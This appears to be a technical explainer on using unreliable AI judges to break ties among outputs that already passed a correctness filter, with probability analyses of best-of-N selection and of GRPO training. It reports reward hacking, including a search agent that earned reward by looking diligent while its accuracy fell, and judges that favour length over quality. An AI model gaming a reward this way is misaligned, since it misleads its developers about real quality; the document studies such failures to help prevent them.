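# Unreliable judges as tie-breakers among outputs that already passed a correctness check

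## How filter-then-rank selection works and why it seems safe

Filter-then-rank selection chooses one output from several that an AI model has produced for the same request. A check first removes the outputs that fail a correctness test. A second program, usually another AI model, then ranks the rest, and the system keeps the top one. Developers use this method when a model answers a user and when they train a model on its own best outputs. The ranking program is often unreliable. Developers tolerate this, usually because the program only ranks outputs that passed the check and can never bring back one that failed.

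### One prompt, sixteen programs

Suppose a user asks a coding model for a function that merges overlapping bookings in a list of room bookings. The system samples 16 programs, which differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. It runs each program against a set of unit tests, short checks that compare the program's result on a known input with the expected result. Ten programs crash or return a wrong list, and six pass every test. A language model then reads the six and picks one to give the user.

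Working systems use filter-then-rank selection. The system in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) keeps a newly generated program only if it compiles and passes every public test. A model then compares each program that passes with the one chosen earlier.

The unit tests are the *filter*, the check an output must pass before any ranking. In mathematics, the filter usually compares the final answer with a known one. Researchers also call a filter a verifier. The six surviving programs are the *approved set*, and the *judge* is the learned scorer that orders them. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) distinguishes a verifier, which maps a prompt and a response to 0 or 1, from a reward model, one common kind of judge, which maps the same pair to any real number. The verifier's output defines correctness, and the reward model is a proxy for correctness that may be noisy.

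The other common judge is a general language model given an instruction. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), the model has to compare the candidates and reply with the number of the best one. Long candidates can be too much for a judge to read all at once, so *Rule2DRC* (2026) describes a tournament in which the judge compares a few at a time and one winner advances from each round. One method tested there also asks the judge twice, with the candidates in swapped order, because the order can affect the verdict.

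A judge that only orders the approved set is a *tie-breaker*. A tie-breaker can be much simpler than a judge. The system in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), which writes programs for industrial controllers, ranks candidates by their test results and settles exact ties in favor of the program generated earlier.

*Best-of-N* samples N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. In the booking example, N is 16, though only six programs are scored. *Rejection sampling* uses the same procedure, then trains the model on the selected outputs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. Lambert describes a version in which a reward model does all the selecting. Adding a filter before the reward model gives filter-then-rank.

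*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains on a group of outputs for each prompt instead of picking a single winner. The filter marks each output 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes outputs that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular and find that most open reasoning models were trained with it. In this kind of training, a tie-breaker is a small reward added to the filter's mark.

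*Self-critique* is a pipeline in which a model, or a copy of it, judges the model's outputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a self-verifier of this kind, which searches solutions for errors, but uses it as a filter rather than a tie-breaker. *Reward hacking* means raising a score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better.

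### What a pass mark leaves out

All six programs work, so a pass/fail check gives them equal credit. Ranking them is still useful because some may be better than others.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, give a stark case from problems that combine images and text. A model's written reasoning arrived at −11. The model then gave 10 as its final answer, 10 was correct, and the filter awarded full marks. This kind of thing became more common with training. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answer correctness alone, its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. The share of responses with a right answer and reasoning that failed to support it rose too, from 1.7% to 6.2%. If one counts only right answers with consistent reasoning, the model barely moved, from 47.3% to 47.4%. (Another model decided what counted as consistent, so these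 figures carry that model's errors.)

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study of code by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed patches written by AI agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged). Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others did not fix the issue or broke something else. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well do better.

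In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) list other flaws a passing patch can have, including needless complexity, duplicated logic and fragile assumptions. In this report, *remaining quality* means all such differences in merit among approved outputs. A good tie-breaker would select for it.

A second reason to rank outputs after filtering them is to avoid wasting computation during training. As a model improves, more prompts produce a *unanimous group*, in which every output gets the same mark from the filter. No output beats the average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *From Absolute to Relative* that the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% late in training. Their tie-breaker sorts outputs by correctness, then by length in coarse steps with shorter outputs first, and then by a reward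 model's preference. This gives the outputs in a unanimous group different rewards, so the model can still learn from these prompts.

### True ties and apparent ties

Two of the six booking programs differ only in their variable names. They are in a *true tie*, meaning that no difference between them matters. A third program rearranges the user's original list as a side effect of sorting it, which no test checks. A fourth returns the right result but repeats a block of code in three places. The third and fourth programs are each in an *apparent tie* with the first two, meaning that there is a difference that matters but the filter does not measure it. If the side effect breaks the user's software, the third program is also a *false positive*, a defective output that passed the filter.

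A judge can help only with apparent ties, where outputs that passed the check still differ in quality. In a true tie no order is correct, but most judges return one anyway, and it may depend on a *style feature*, a property such as extra length, headings or a confident tone that changes the score without adding merit. Some designs let the judge declare a tie. Jia and colleagues let their judge place several outputs in one tier, and if all the approved outputs land in the same tier, none of them gains or loses anything.

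Xu and colleagues measured how often approved programs are wrong. They use the term "one-sided verifiability" to mean that a failed check proves a program is faulty, but a pass doesn't prove it is correct. On two programming benchmarks, 20% to 26% of the programs that passed the public tests were incorrect, and on a third about 65% were. At these rates, an approved set of six would contain, on average, between just over one and about four wrong programs. The programs came from small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and public tests often cover few cases, so a stronger model combined with a fuller test suite may leave fewer errors.

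Larger repairs are harder to sort. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Running all of the developers' available tests showed that 68 were incorrect. The auditors also generated new tests to find inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the human reference fix. These flagged 260 patches, most of which the developers' tests had missed. A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong, so the auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Even a careful human comparing two patches may therefore be unable to tell which kind of tie it is.

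Some evidence suggests that true ties also occur. Sun and colleagues compared passing patches that an older and a newer model had written for the same issue, using 71 issues for the Claude models and 56 for DeepSeek's. They checked the patches with CodeQL, a tool that scans source code for known kinds of defect, and most of the paired differences were zero. This may mean that the patches were equally good, or only that CodeQL doesn't detect what a maintainer would object to. METR's results make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

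### The case for safety

Without a filter, a judge can rank a wrong response near the top. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes an ordinary best-of-N experiment in which a reward model placed one such response at the 99.8th percentile of everything it scored. The response was long and set out its mathematics step by step, but it was wrong. A filter that compared its answer with the known one would have rejected it before the reward model scored it.

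This protection does not depend on how good the judge is. Suppose a training method adds a bonus to the filter's mark according to rank. Niu and colleagues use

$$\text{reward} = \text{mark} + \tau \tanh\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r} - 1\right),$$

where the mark is 0 or 1, $r$ is the output's rank (1 is best) and $r_{\max}$ is the last rank. The tanh function stays below 1, so the bonus always lies between 0 and $\tau$. Take $\tau = 0.2$ for illustration. A failing output then gets less than 0.2 and a passing one gets at least 1, and no mistake by the judge, however gross, can close that gap. As *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) notes, a bounded bonus preserves the ordering that the answer check sets. HERO, a training method from Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, likewise confines a reward model's scores to bands that the filter fixes.

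*PRISM* (2026) applies the same idea at inference time. It gives every solution with an accepted final answer a score of at least 0.5 and uses the quality of the reasoning steps only to rank solutions above that floor. But the verdict on the final answer also comes from a language model, so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a search agent on a sum of separate rewards: one for a correct answer, plus rewards and penalties for things like staying close to the retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches. Each term counted whether or not the answer was right, so the agent could earn reward just for looking diligent. The training score climbed to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the extra terms by a factor that is zero when the answer is entirely wrong and grows as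 the answer improves, and reports that the reward hacking stopped. The case supports tie-breaking judges only by analogy, because the extra terms were fixed formulas computed from the agent's transcript, with no learned judge involved. But the same reasoning applies, since a model can't earn reward from secondary qualities alone if they count only when the answer is right.

All of this assumes that the filter is hard to fool, as many researchers have believed. Gupta and Joshi disagree. They cite an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which says that checkable rewards nearly eliminate reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

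Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this. The filter has already settled the question that matters most, so the judge's worst mistake is to prefer a fair answer to a better one. A judge with no skill at all amounts to drawing a name from a hat, which is what the system would have done without it. And a model in training cannot profit from flattering the judge, since flattery earns nothing until the answer is right. The argument contains three separate claims:

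1. The tie-breaker cannot let wrong answers through.
2. The tie-breaker cannot do worse than a random pick from the approved set.
3. The tie-breaker cannot teach a model to please the judge.

The first claim depends largely on what "wrong" means. If it means "failed the filter", the claim is true by definition and of little use to users, who care whether the program does what they asked for. Assessing the claim in that sense requires knowing how many false positives the approved set contains, and whether the judge picks them more or less often than chance would.

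The second claim can be tested by running the same pipeline twice, once with the judge and once with a random draw. Lambert's companion code for rejection sampling includes such a control. It trains one model on outputs that a reward model selected and another on outputs picked at random. If the first model does not beat the second, the reward model or the sampled outputs have supplied no useful signal. If a bad judge's errors are unrelated to the quality of the outputs, the system would perform about as well as it would with a random draw. The claim fails if its errors consistently favour the worse outputs in the approved set.

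Only training can test the third. Verma's factor removes the reward for politeness when an answer is wrong but keeps it when the answer is right, so a model that gets most of its answers right will receive it often. Whether that changes how the model writes, and whether any such habit carries over to prompts it answers incorrectly, depends on how much weight the training algorithm gives to a small bonus.

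## The mathematics of a single choice: what a noisy score picks once correctness is fixed

Before any training takes place, the judge makes one choice among several outputs that passed the filter, and the user gets the one it scores highest. Elementary probability shows how much a poor judge can worsen this choice. It also bears on two claims used to argue that tie-breaking is safe: that a tie-breaker cannot let wrong answers through, and that it cannot do worse than a random pick.

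### A score with four ingredients

Suppose that a judge's score for an output is

$$S = 2C + 0.3Q + 0.5L + \varepsilon.$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and half of all outputs are correct. $Q$ is quality apart from correctness, and $L$ is a style feature such as length. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so one unit of either is one standard deviation. The last term is random noise, also normal, with variance 0.25. All four are independent. The weights are illustrative, not fitted to a real judge. They describe a judge that is good at spotting wrong outputs, weak at recognising quality and easily swayed by length.

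The variances of independent terms add. Correctness has a variance of 0.25, and doubling correctness quadruples its variance, so it contributes 1.00 to a total of 1.59.

| Part of the score | Variance | Share before the filter | Share after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.00 | 63% | 0% |
| Remaining quality | 0.09 | 6% | 15% |
| Length | 0.25 | 16% | 42% |
| Noise | 0.25 | 16% | 42% |

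After the filter, every surviving output has $C = 1$. Each score contains the same 2 points for correctness, which cannot affect the order. The variance falls to 0.59, and the score's correlations with quality and length are

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.59}} \approx 0.39 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.59}} \approx 0.65.$$

The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. So if eight outputs pass and the one the judge scores highest is chosen, its expected quality is 0.39 × 1.42 = 0.56 standard deviations above that of a random passing output, and its expected length is 0.65 × 1.42 = 0.93 standard deviations above. A perfect judge of quality would gain the full 1.42. This judge is still better than a random choice, but it changes the length of what users receive more than the quality.

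The judge's own scores would overstate the gain. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the winner of best-of-N outscores a fresh random output at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 89% when N is 8. In the worked example, the winner reaches that 89% maximum on the judge's score, but it has higher quality than a random approved output only about 66% of the time.

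### When style and quality pull apart

So far length has been unrelated to quality. In practice the two may be negatively correlated, since padding can bury the useful part of an answer, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected some passing patches for being verbose. Let $r$ be the correlation between $L$ and $Q$. The covariance of the score with quality becomes $0.3 + 0.5r$, and the score's variance among approved outputs becomes $0.59 + 0.3r$. The results for a choice among eight are:

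| Correlation of length with quality | Gain in quality | Gain in length | Right output outscores wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | +0.93 | 96.7% |
| −0.3 | +0.30 | +0.82 | 97.7% |
| −0.6 | 0 | +0.71 | 98.6% |
| −0.8 | −0.24 | +0.63 | 99.2% |

When the correlation between style and quality is −0.6, the judge is exactly as useful as a random draw. Below that it does worse, so a tie-breaker is not always harmless. A judge does harm when its weight on style, multiplied by the strength of the negative correlation, exceeds its weight on quality. It can therefore put a positive weight on quality and still select against it. More candidates don't help, and at a correlation of −0.8, going from 8 approved outputs to 16 increases the loss from 0.24 to 0.30.

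Whether real judges fall on the wrong side of this threshold depends on how strongly style affects their scores. Tests on equally correct answers can measure that effect.

### Why a good test result can mislead

The last column of the table gives the judge's accuracy when it compares a correct output with an incorrect one. This accuracy rises as the judge gets worse at choosing among correct outputs, because length and quality partly cancel in the score when they are negatively correlated, leaving less variation to obscure the 2 points for correctness. A developer who used this accuracy to choose among the four judges would pick the one that does worse than a random draw among correct outputs.

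Even the judge in the top row is much less accurate as a tie-breaker than its results on mixed answers suggest. It picks the better of two approved outputs 63% of the time, compared with 97% for picking a right output over a wrong one. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. A measure that predicts well over a wide range of cases predicts less well once selection has narrowed that range. Height helps predict who could play professional basketball, but it is much less useful for predicting which professional is best, since nearly all of them are tall. A correctness filter also narrows the range, and it removes the difference that the judge was best at detecting.

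*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the effect on real text. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and over the whole pool its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with stored reference scores. Adding one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt raised the correlation to 0.82. It also raised the share of pairs that the judge ordered correctly from 67.6% to 88.2% (excluding pairs with tied scores). The increase came from the new, easy pairs, 98.2% of which the judge ordered correctly. It still ordered only 67.6% of the pairs of similar answers correctly.

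The 0.47 correlation overstates how well the judge can choose among answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts. Some prompts drew poor answers from every model, and the judge's scores and the reference scores were both low on those prompts, which raised the overall correlation. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and picking the judge's favourite captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect chooser would have made over a random one.

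Part of this weakness came from rounding. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the comparisons were ties. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. However, direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers. None of these answers had gone through a correctness filter, so the study supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the drop would be among answers that had passed one.

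The drop is sometimes small. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured how often a correct patch outscores an incorrect one on SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 79% when the patches could come from different issues and 75% when both came from the same issue. But even the same-issue pairs contain one correct and one incorrect patch, so the judge can still use correctness, the easiest difference to detect.

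### The most that a judge can do with k outputs

A hostile judge, which always picks the approved output a user would like least, can still only pick from the approved set, and this limits the harm it can do.

Take any property that an approved output may have, such as a needless comment on every line, and let $p$ be its frequency among approved outputs for the prompt. Suppose $k$ of them, drawn independently, reach the judge. The judge can return an output with the property only if at least one of the $k$ has it. All $k$ lack it with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

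$$P(\text{chosen output has the property}) \le 1-(1-p)^k \le kp.$$

The second inequality holds because the chance of at least one output with the property cannot exceed the expected number of them, $kp$, so choosing from $k$ approved outputs makes a property at most $k$ times as common. Beirami and colleagues use the same expression, $(1-(1-p)^n)/p$, to bound how far best-of-N can shift the probability of a single output. A judge reaches the upper limit, $1-(1-p)^k$, by ranking every output with the property above every output without it. If it ranks outputs with the property last, the frequency falls to $p^k$, so a judge can also nearly eliminate a good property that most outputs share. For example, if 80% of approved outputs explain their reasoning, a judge that ranks those last would return one only 17% of the time when choosing from eight.

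The limit holds for any judge, however it produces its scores. It also applies to systems that rank first and check afterwards. The method in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* works down the ranking and returns the first output that the verifier accepts. For a fixed pool, filtering first would choose the same output, so $k$ is still the number in the pool that would pass. The method's efficiency guarantee assumes that an output with a higher score is at least as likely to pass as one with a lower score. A judge could satisfy this assumption about correctness and still rank the passing outputs badly.

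### False positives under a judge

The most important property a judge might favor is incorrectness. Suppose 5% of the outputs that pass the check are wrong. A random pick is then wrong 5% of the time. A judge that always prefers wrong outputs picks one with probability $1-0.95^8$, or 34%, when it chooses from eight approved outputs. The probability is 10% with two outputs, 19% with four and 56% with sixteen.

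These are worst cases. In the worked example, suppose that false positives are on average one standard deviation longer than sound outputs, and that the judge detects no other difference. They then start with a half-point advantage, and the share of wrong answers among the judge's picks from eight rises from 5% to about 11%. If the judge instead detects the fault that the filter missed, and wrong outputs lose the usual 2 points, the share falls below 0.1%. The first claim in the case for safety is therefore false in the sense that users care about, because a tie-breaker can raise the share of wrong answers or reduce it to almost zero, depending on how it scores the wrong outputs that passed the filter.

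Iyengar makes the same point more generally. When a system picks at random among accepted candidates, its accuracy equals the filter's *precision*, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. When it picks the candidate with the top score, its accuracy approaches the precision at the very top of the score range as the number of candidates grows. That may be higher or lower than the filter's overall precision, and finding out which requires data.

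The false-positive rate can also vary between prompts, which an average of 5% can hide. Because $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ grows, this variation lowers the worst-case error rate. If half of the prompts have no false positives and the other half have a 10% rate, the worst possible judge picks a wrong output 28% of the time rather than 34%. If the false positives all come from a few prompts where every approved output is wrong, the judge's choice doesn't affect the error rate. If every prompt has the same number of approved outputs, 34% is therefore also a ceiling on the average error rate across prompts.

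False positives make up a larger share of the approved outputs on hard prompts. Suppose a filter passes every right output and one in ten wrong ones. If the model gets a prompt right 90% of the time, about 1% of the approved outputs are wrong. If it gets a prompt right 10% of the time, about 47% are wrong. The filter is equally strict in both cases, but on the hard prompt it receives far more wrong outputs and far fewer right ones.

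Drawing more samples can make this worse even without a judge. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a system that keeps sampling until an output passes. Each further attempt is less likely to produce the first correct solution and more likely to produce a false positive, so the expected benefit peaks after very few attempts. In one calculation, where a false positive does ten times as much harm as a correct solution does good, the best number of attempts is zero. A tie-breaker that favours false positives adds to this problem. One that detects them would offset some of it, except on prompts where every approved output is a false positive.

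### When more candidates make things worse

In the worked example, more candidates always help if length and quality are unrelated. The gain in quality is 0.39 times the expected maximum of $k$ normal draws, which grows without limit but very slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general result for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normal, quality and noise contribute to the winner's expected advantage in score in proportion to their variances. Quality has 15% of the remaining variance in the worked example, so it accounts for 15% of that advantage. The winner's expected quality is always lower than its score suggests, but choosing from more candidates doesn't reduce it.

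Their experiments came out differently. Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and used these to select outputs. As N grew, the gold score of the selected outputs rose and then fell. They describe the curve with

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs from what the model would ordinarily write. For best-of-N they computed it as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond twice that distance the system would do better not to select at all. They settled on the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment that went up to 60,000.

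If true quality and independent noise are both normally distributed, the noise cannot produce a fall. Either the noise had some other distribution or something else caused the fall. Gao and colleagues expect that the main cause was extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for extreme ones. In their example, longer answers are usually better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is always better.

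If a judge scores outputs by length alone, its picks can get worse as the number of outputs grows. Let an output's true merit be $L - 0.4L^2$, where $L$ is its length in standard deviations above average. Merit then rises with length up to $L = 1.25$ and falls after that. Compared with a random pick, the judge's pick is better by 0.56 with two outputs, 0.86 with eight, and 0.66 with 32. With 1,000 outputs it is worse by about 0.6, because the longest of them is nearly always far too long.

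Better training data pushes the peak higher, but at a steep price. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat selection as choosing among normal draws with the help of $M$ noisy comparisons. They prove that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, \mathrm{KL})}.$$

Squaring the number of comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by only about 40%. It also follows that a system should select harder only as fast as the logarithm of its data grows. They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and the predicted curve fitted the peaks closely. (For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well.)

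### Finding the turning point

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turn the rise and fall into a method for choosing N. Rank all the outputs a model might produce by the judge's score, and let $u$ be an output's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The winner of best-of-N has position $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, which piles up near 1 as N grows. If $t(u)$ is the average true merit of outputs at position $u$, the turning point is the N that solves

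$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

They call this N the hacking threshold, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of outputs for which both the judge's score and the true merit are known. They prove that as N grows, expected merit either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The four possible patterns are therefore steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline.

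They state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative merit, which is too general, because expected merit can turn twice if merit rises, falls and rises again along the judge's scale. With $t(u) = 8u - 13.5u^2 + \tfrac{20}{3}u^3$, for example, expected merit rises to 1.25 at N = 2, falls to 1.14 around N = 18 and then rises slowly towards 1.17. If merit turns only once, as in the length example, expected merit can turn at most once, but a developer using HedgeTune would do well to look at the whole curve.

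*Soft best-of-N* can also limit reliance on the judge without changing N. It picks each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. At $\lambda = 0$ this is a random draw, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a judge that was perfect except in the top 5% of its scores, where higher scores meant lower merit. With about 50 or more candidates, tuning $\lambda$ gave 10% more true reward than always taking the top score. When the judge conflicted with true merit throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the judge.

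Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) also allow negative weights in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. They paired an image-and-text model with an artificial judge on multiple-choice science questions and used 200 questions to set the weights. When the judge's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly what guessing would achieve, the best weight was negative, so the system did better by counting the judge's preference against an answer. A consistently misleading tie-breaker can therefore still be useful, if someone has checked which way it misleads.

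### What the filter changes

How strongly selection favors the judge's errors depends on the number of approved outputs, not the number of samples. In the booking example, the system drew 16 programs but scored only six. By the formula that Gao and colleagues used, choosing from six gives a divergence of about 0.96, compared with 10 in their largest experiment. Even 0.96 may be too high, because Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula gives only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed 0.69, however many samples the system draws. If the approved programs are nearly identical, the judge's choice makes little difference. On easy prompts, though, nearly every sample passes, so a system that draws hundreds of samples will give the judge hundreds to choose from.

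The filter also changes the shape of the curve. Without it, much of the early rise comes from the judge rejecting wrong outputs. Once the filter has removed those outputs, the judge can affect only quality, and the curve may rise slightly or not at all. In the worked example, with a correlation of −0.8 between length and quality, the unfiltered system improves at first because it picks correct outputs more often, while the tie-breaker lowers quality from the second candidate on. An N that is safe for unfiltered outputs may therefore be far too large for approved ones.

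HedgeTune would therefore need a sample of approved outputs with known quality. The filter's own mark cannot serve as the true merit because every approved output has the same mark. If $t(u)$ is constant, the equation for the turning point holds at every N, so it cannot identify a particular N. The calibration needs labels for what the filter does not measure, such as a maintainer's verdict on a patch that passed its tests. A developer who finds from these labels that the judge helps only up to eight approved outputs could give it a random eight whenever more than eight pass the filter.

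## The mathematics of training: how a small tie-breaking reward gains full weight

Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, so a bad tie-breaker spoils one answer at a time. Training makes the model more likely to write outputs like those that earned rewards, so a tie-breaker's preferences can build up. Developers usually keep the tie-breaking bonus small to limit this. But a widely used training algorithm rescales rewards before applying them, and when all the outputs in a group get the same correctness result, the rescaling almost completely cancels the effect of keeping the bonus small.

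### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives each output a reward $R_i$. It then calculates an *advantage*, which measures how much better the output did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R + \epsilon}.$$

$\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm raises the probability of the words in an output if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two restraints on this process. One, called clipping, limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a word's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting from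 a reference model.

In the booking example, six of the 16 programs passed. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each passing program has an advantage of 1.25 and each failing one has −0.75. If all 16 had passed, every advantage would be zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on the same scale. The squared advantages in a group add up to one less than the number of outputs, whether the rewards differ by 1 or by 0.001. This does little harm when each reward is simply pass or fail. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of models that recommend items to users, calculates that for groups of eight with both passes and failures, the division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. When rewards can take fractional values, the factor can be much larger.

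### Why the size of the bonus cancels

Suppose that every output in a group has passed and that a tie-breaker adds a bonus $\lambda b_i$ to each mark of 1, where $b_i$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ is a small weight. The mean reward is $1 + \lambda \bar b$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda s_b$. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter put these into the formula for the advantage. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\lambda$ leaves

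$$A_i = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{s_b + \epsilon/\lambda}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ appears only in the term $\epsilon/\lambda$. With the values used, $\epsilon = 0.000001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that term is 0.00001, which is far too small to matter unless the judge's scores are almost identical.

Take a group of four correct outputs with bonuses of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and then multiply the bonuses by ten:

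| Output | Small bonus | Advantage | Bonus × 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | −1.1618 | 0.00 | −1.1619 |
| B | 0.01 | −0.3873 | 0.10 | −0.3873 |
| C | 0.02 | +0.3873 | 0.20 | +0.3873 |
| D | 0.03 | +1.1618 | 0.30 | +1.1619 |

The advantages barely change. Even if the original bonuses were ten thousand times smaller, D's advantage would still be 0.65. For comparison, a correct output in a group where two of four pass has an advantage of 0.87. An output that the judge prefers by a few hundredths of a point therefore gets a larger advantage than a correct output gets when half the group is wrong.

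Training makes A and B less likely even though they are also correct. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is unavoidable when nearly all outputs are correct and a length penalty separates them. Correct outputs that are longer than average then get negative advantages, however small the penalty.

Bounding the bonus guarantees that a passing output earns more than a failing one, but it limits the judge's influence only when the group contains a failing output.

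### What changes in a mixed group

Li, Lou and colleagues also derive a formula that covers both kinds of group. If $C_i$ is the filter's mark, then, leaving out $\epsilon$,

$$A_i = \frac{(C_i - \bar C) + \lambda(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_b^2 + 2\lambda\sigma_{Cb}}},$$

where $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the marks and the judge's scores, and $\sigma_{Cb}$ is their covariance. In a unanimous group, $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_{Cb}$ are zero and $\lambda$ cancels. In a mixed group, the variation in the marks usually dominates the denominator and $\lambda$ keeps most of its meaning.

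Suppose two of four outputs fail and get nothing, while the two that pass get bonuses of 0.00 and 0.03. The advantages of the two passing outputs differ by only 0.05. In the unanimous group, the same 0.03 difference in bonus between A and D produced a gap of 2.32, about 45 times as large. Multiplying the bonuses by ten widens the gap in the mixed group from 0.05 to 0.44, so the developer's choice of weight matters here.

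Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, found the same cancellation with a length penalty. To stop models from repeatedly rechecking an answer they had already reached, they gave each correct output a reward of $1 - \beta L$, where $L$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) spent on rechecking. When all the outputs are correct, the advantage is approximately $-(L_i - \bar L)/s_L$, which doesn't contain $\beta$. But $\beta$ still affected the results of a whole GRPO run. The smaller of two values gave 4.0% higher accuracy but a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. Mixed groups can explain this, especially as the penalties were large. They started at roughly 0.28 and 0.70, with about 1,400 tokens of rechecking per output.

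Li, Lou and colleagues report a run with a much smaller penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an existing length penalty that applies only to correct answers and is worth at most $\lambda$. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the results after 800 steps were:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Penalty of at most 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
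| Penalty of at most 0.20 | 60.5% | 1,265 |

A penalty that subtracted at most 0.01 from a correct answer's reward cut response length by three quarters and lowered accuracy by 11 points. Making the penalty 20 times larger barely changed the length but lowered accuracy further. On the harder AIME24 problems, accuracy stayed at about 41% in all three runs. Li, Lou and colleagues blame the penalty's own formula, which divides differences in length by their standard deviation and so exaggerates small differences on easy prompts, where the lengths are similar. The cancellation of $\lambda$ would also do the most damage on easy prompts, because they produce more all-correct groups, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

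Gwak and Ritter caution that how far the model's parameters move depends not only on the advantages in such calculations but also on the gradients of the individual outputs, clipping and the penalty for drift. For instance, if four correct outputs are almost identical in wording, raising the probability of D and lowering that of A will largely cancel out. The judge has most influence when the approved outputs are equally correct but written differently.

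### Success makes the judge more important

If each output passes independently with probability $p$, all $G$ outputs in a group pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight:

| Chance that an output passes | All pass | Mixed | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 83.2% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 57.0% | under 0.1% |
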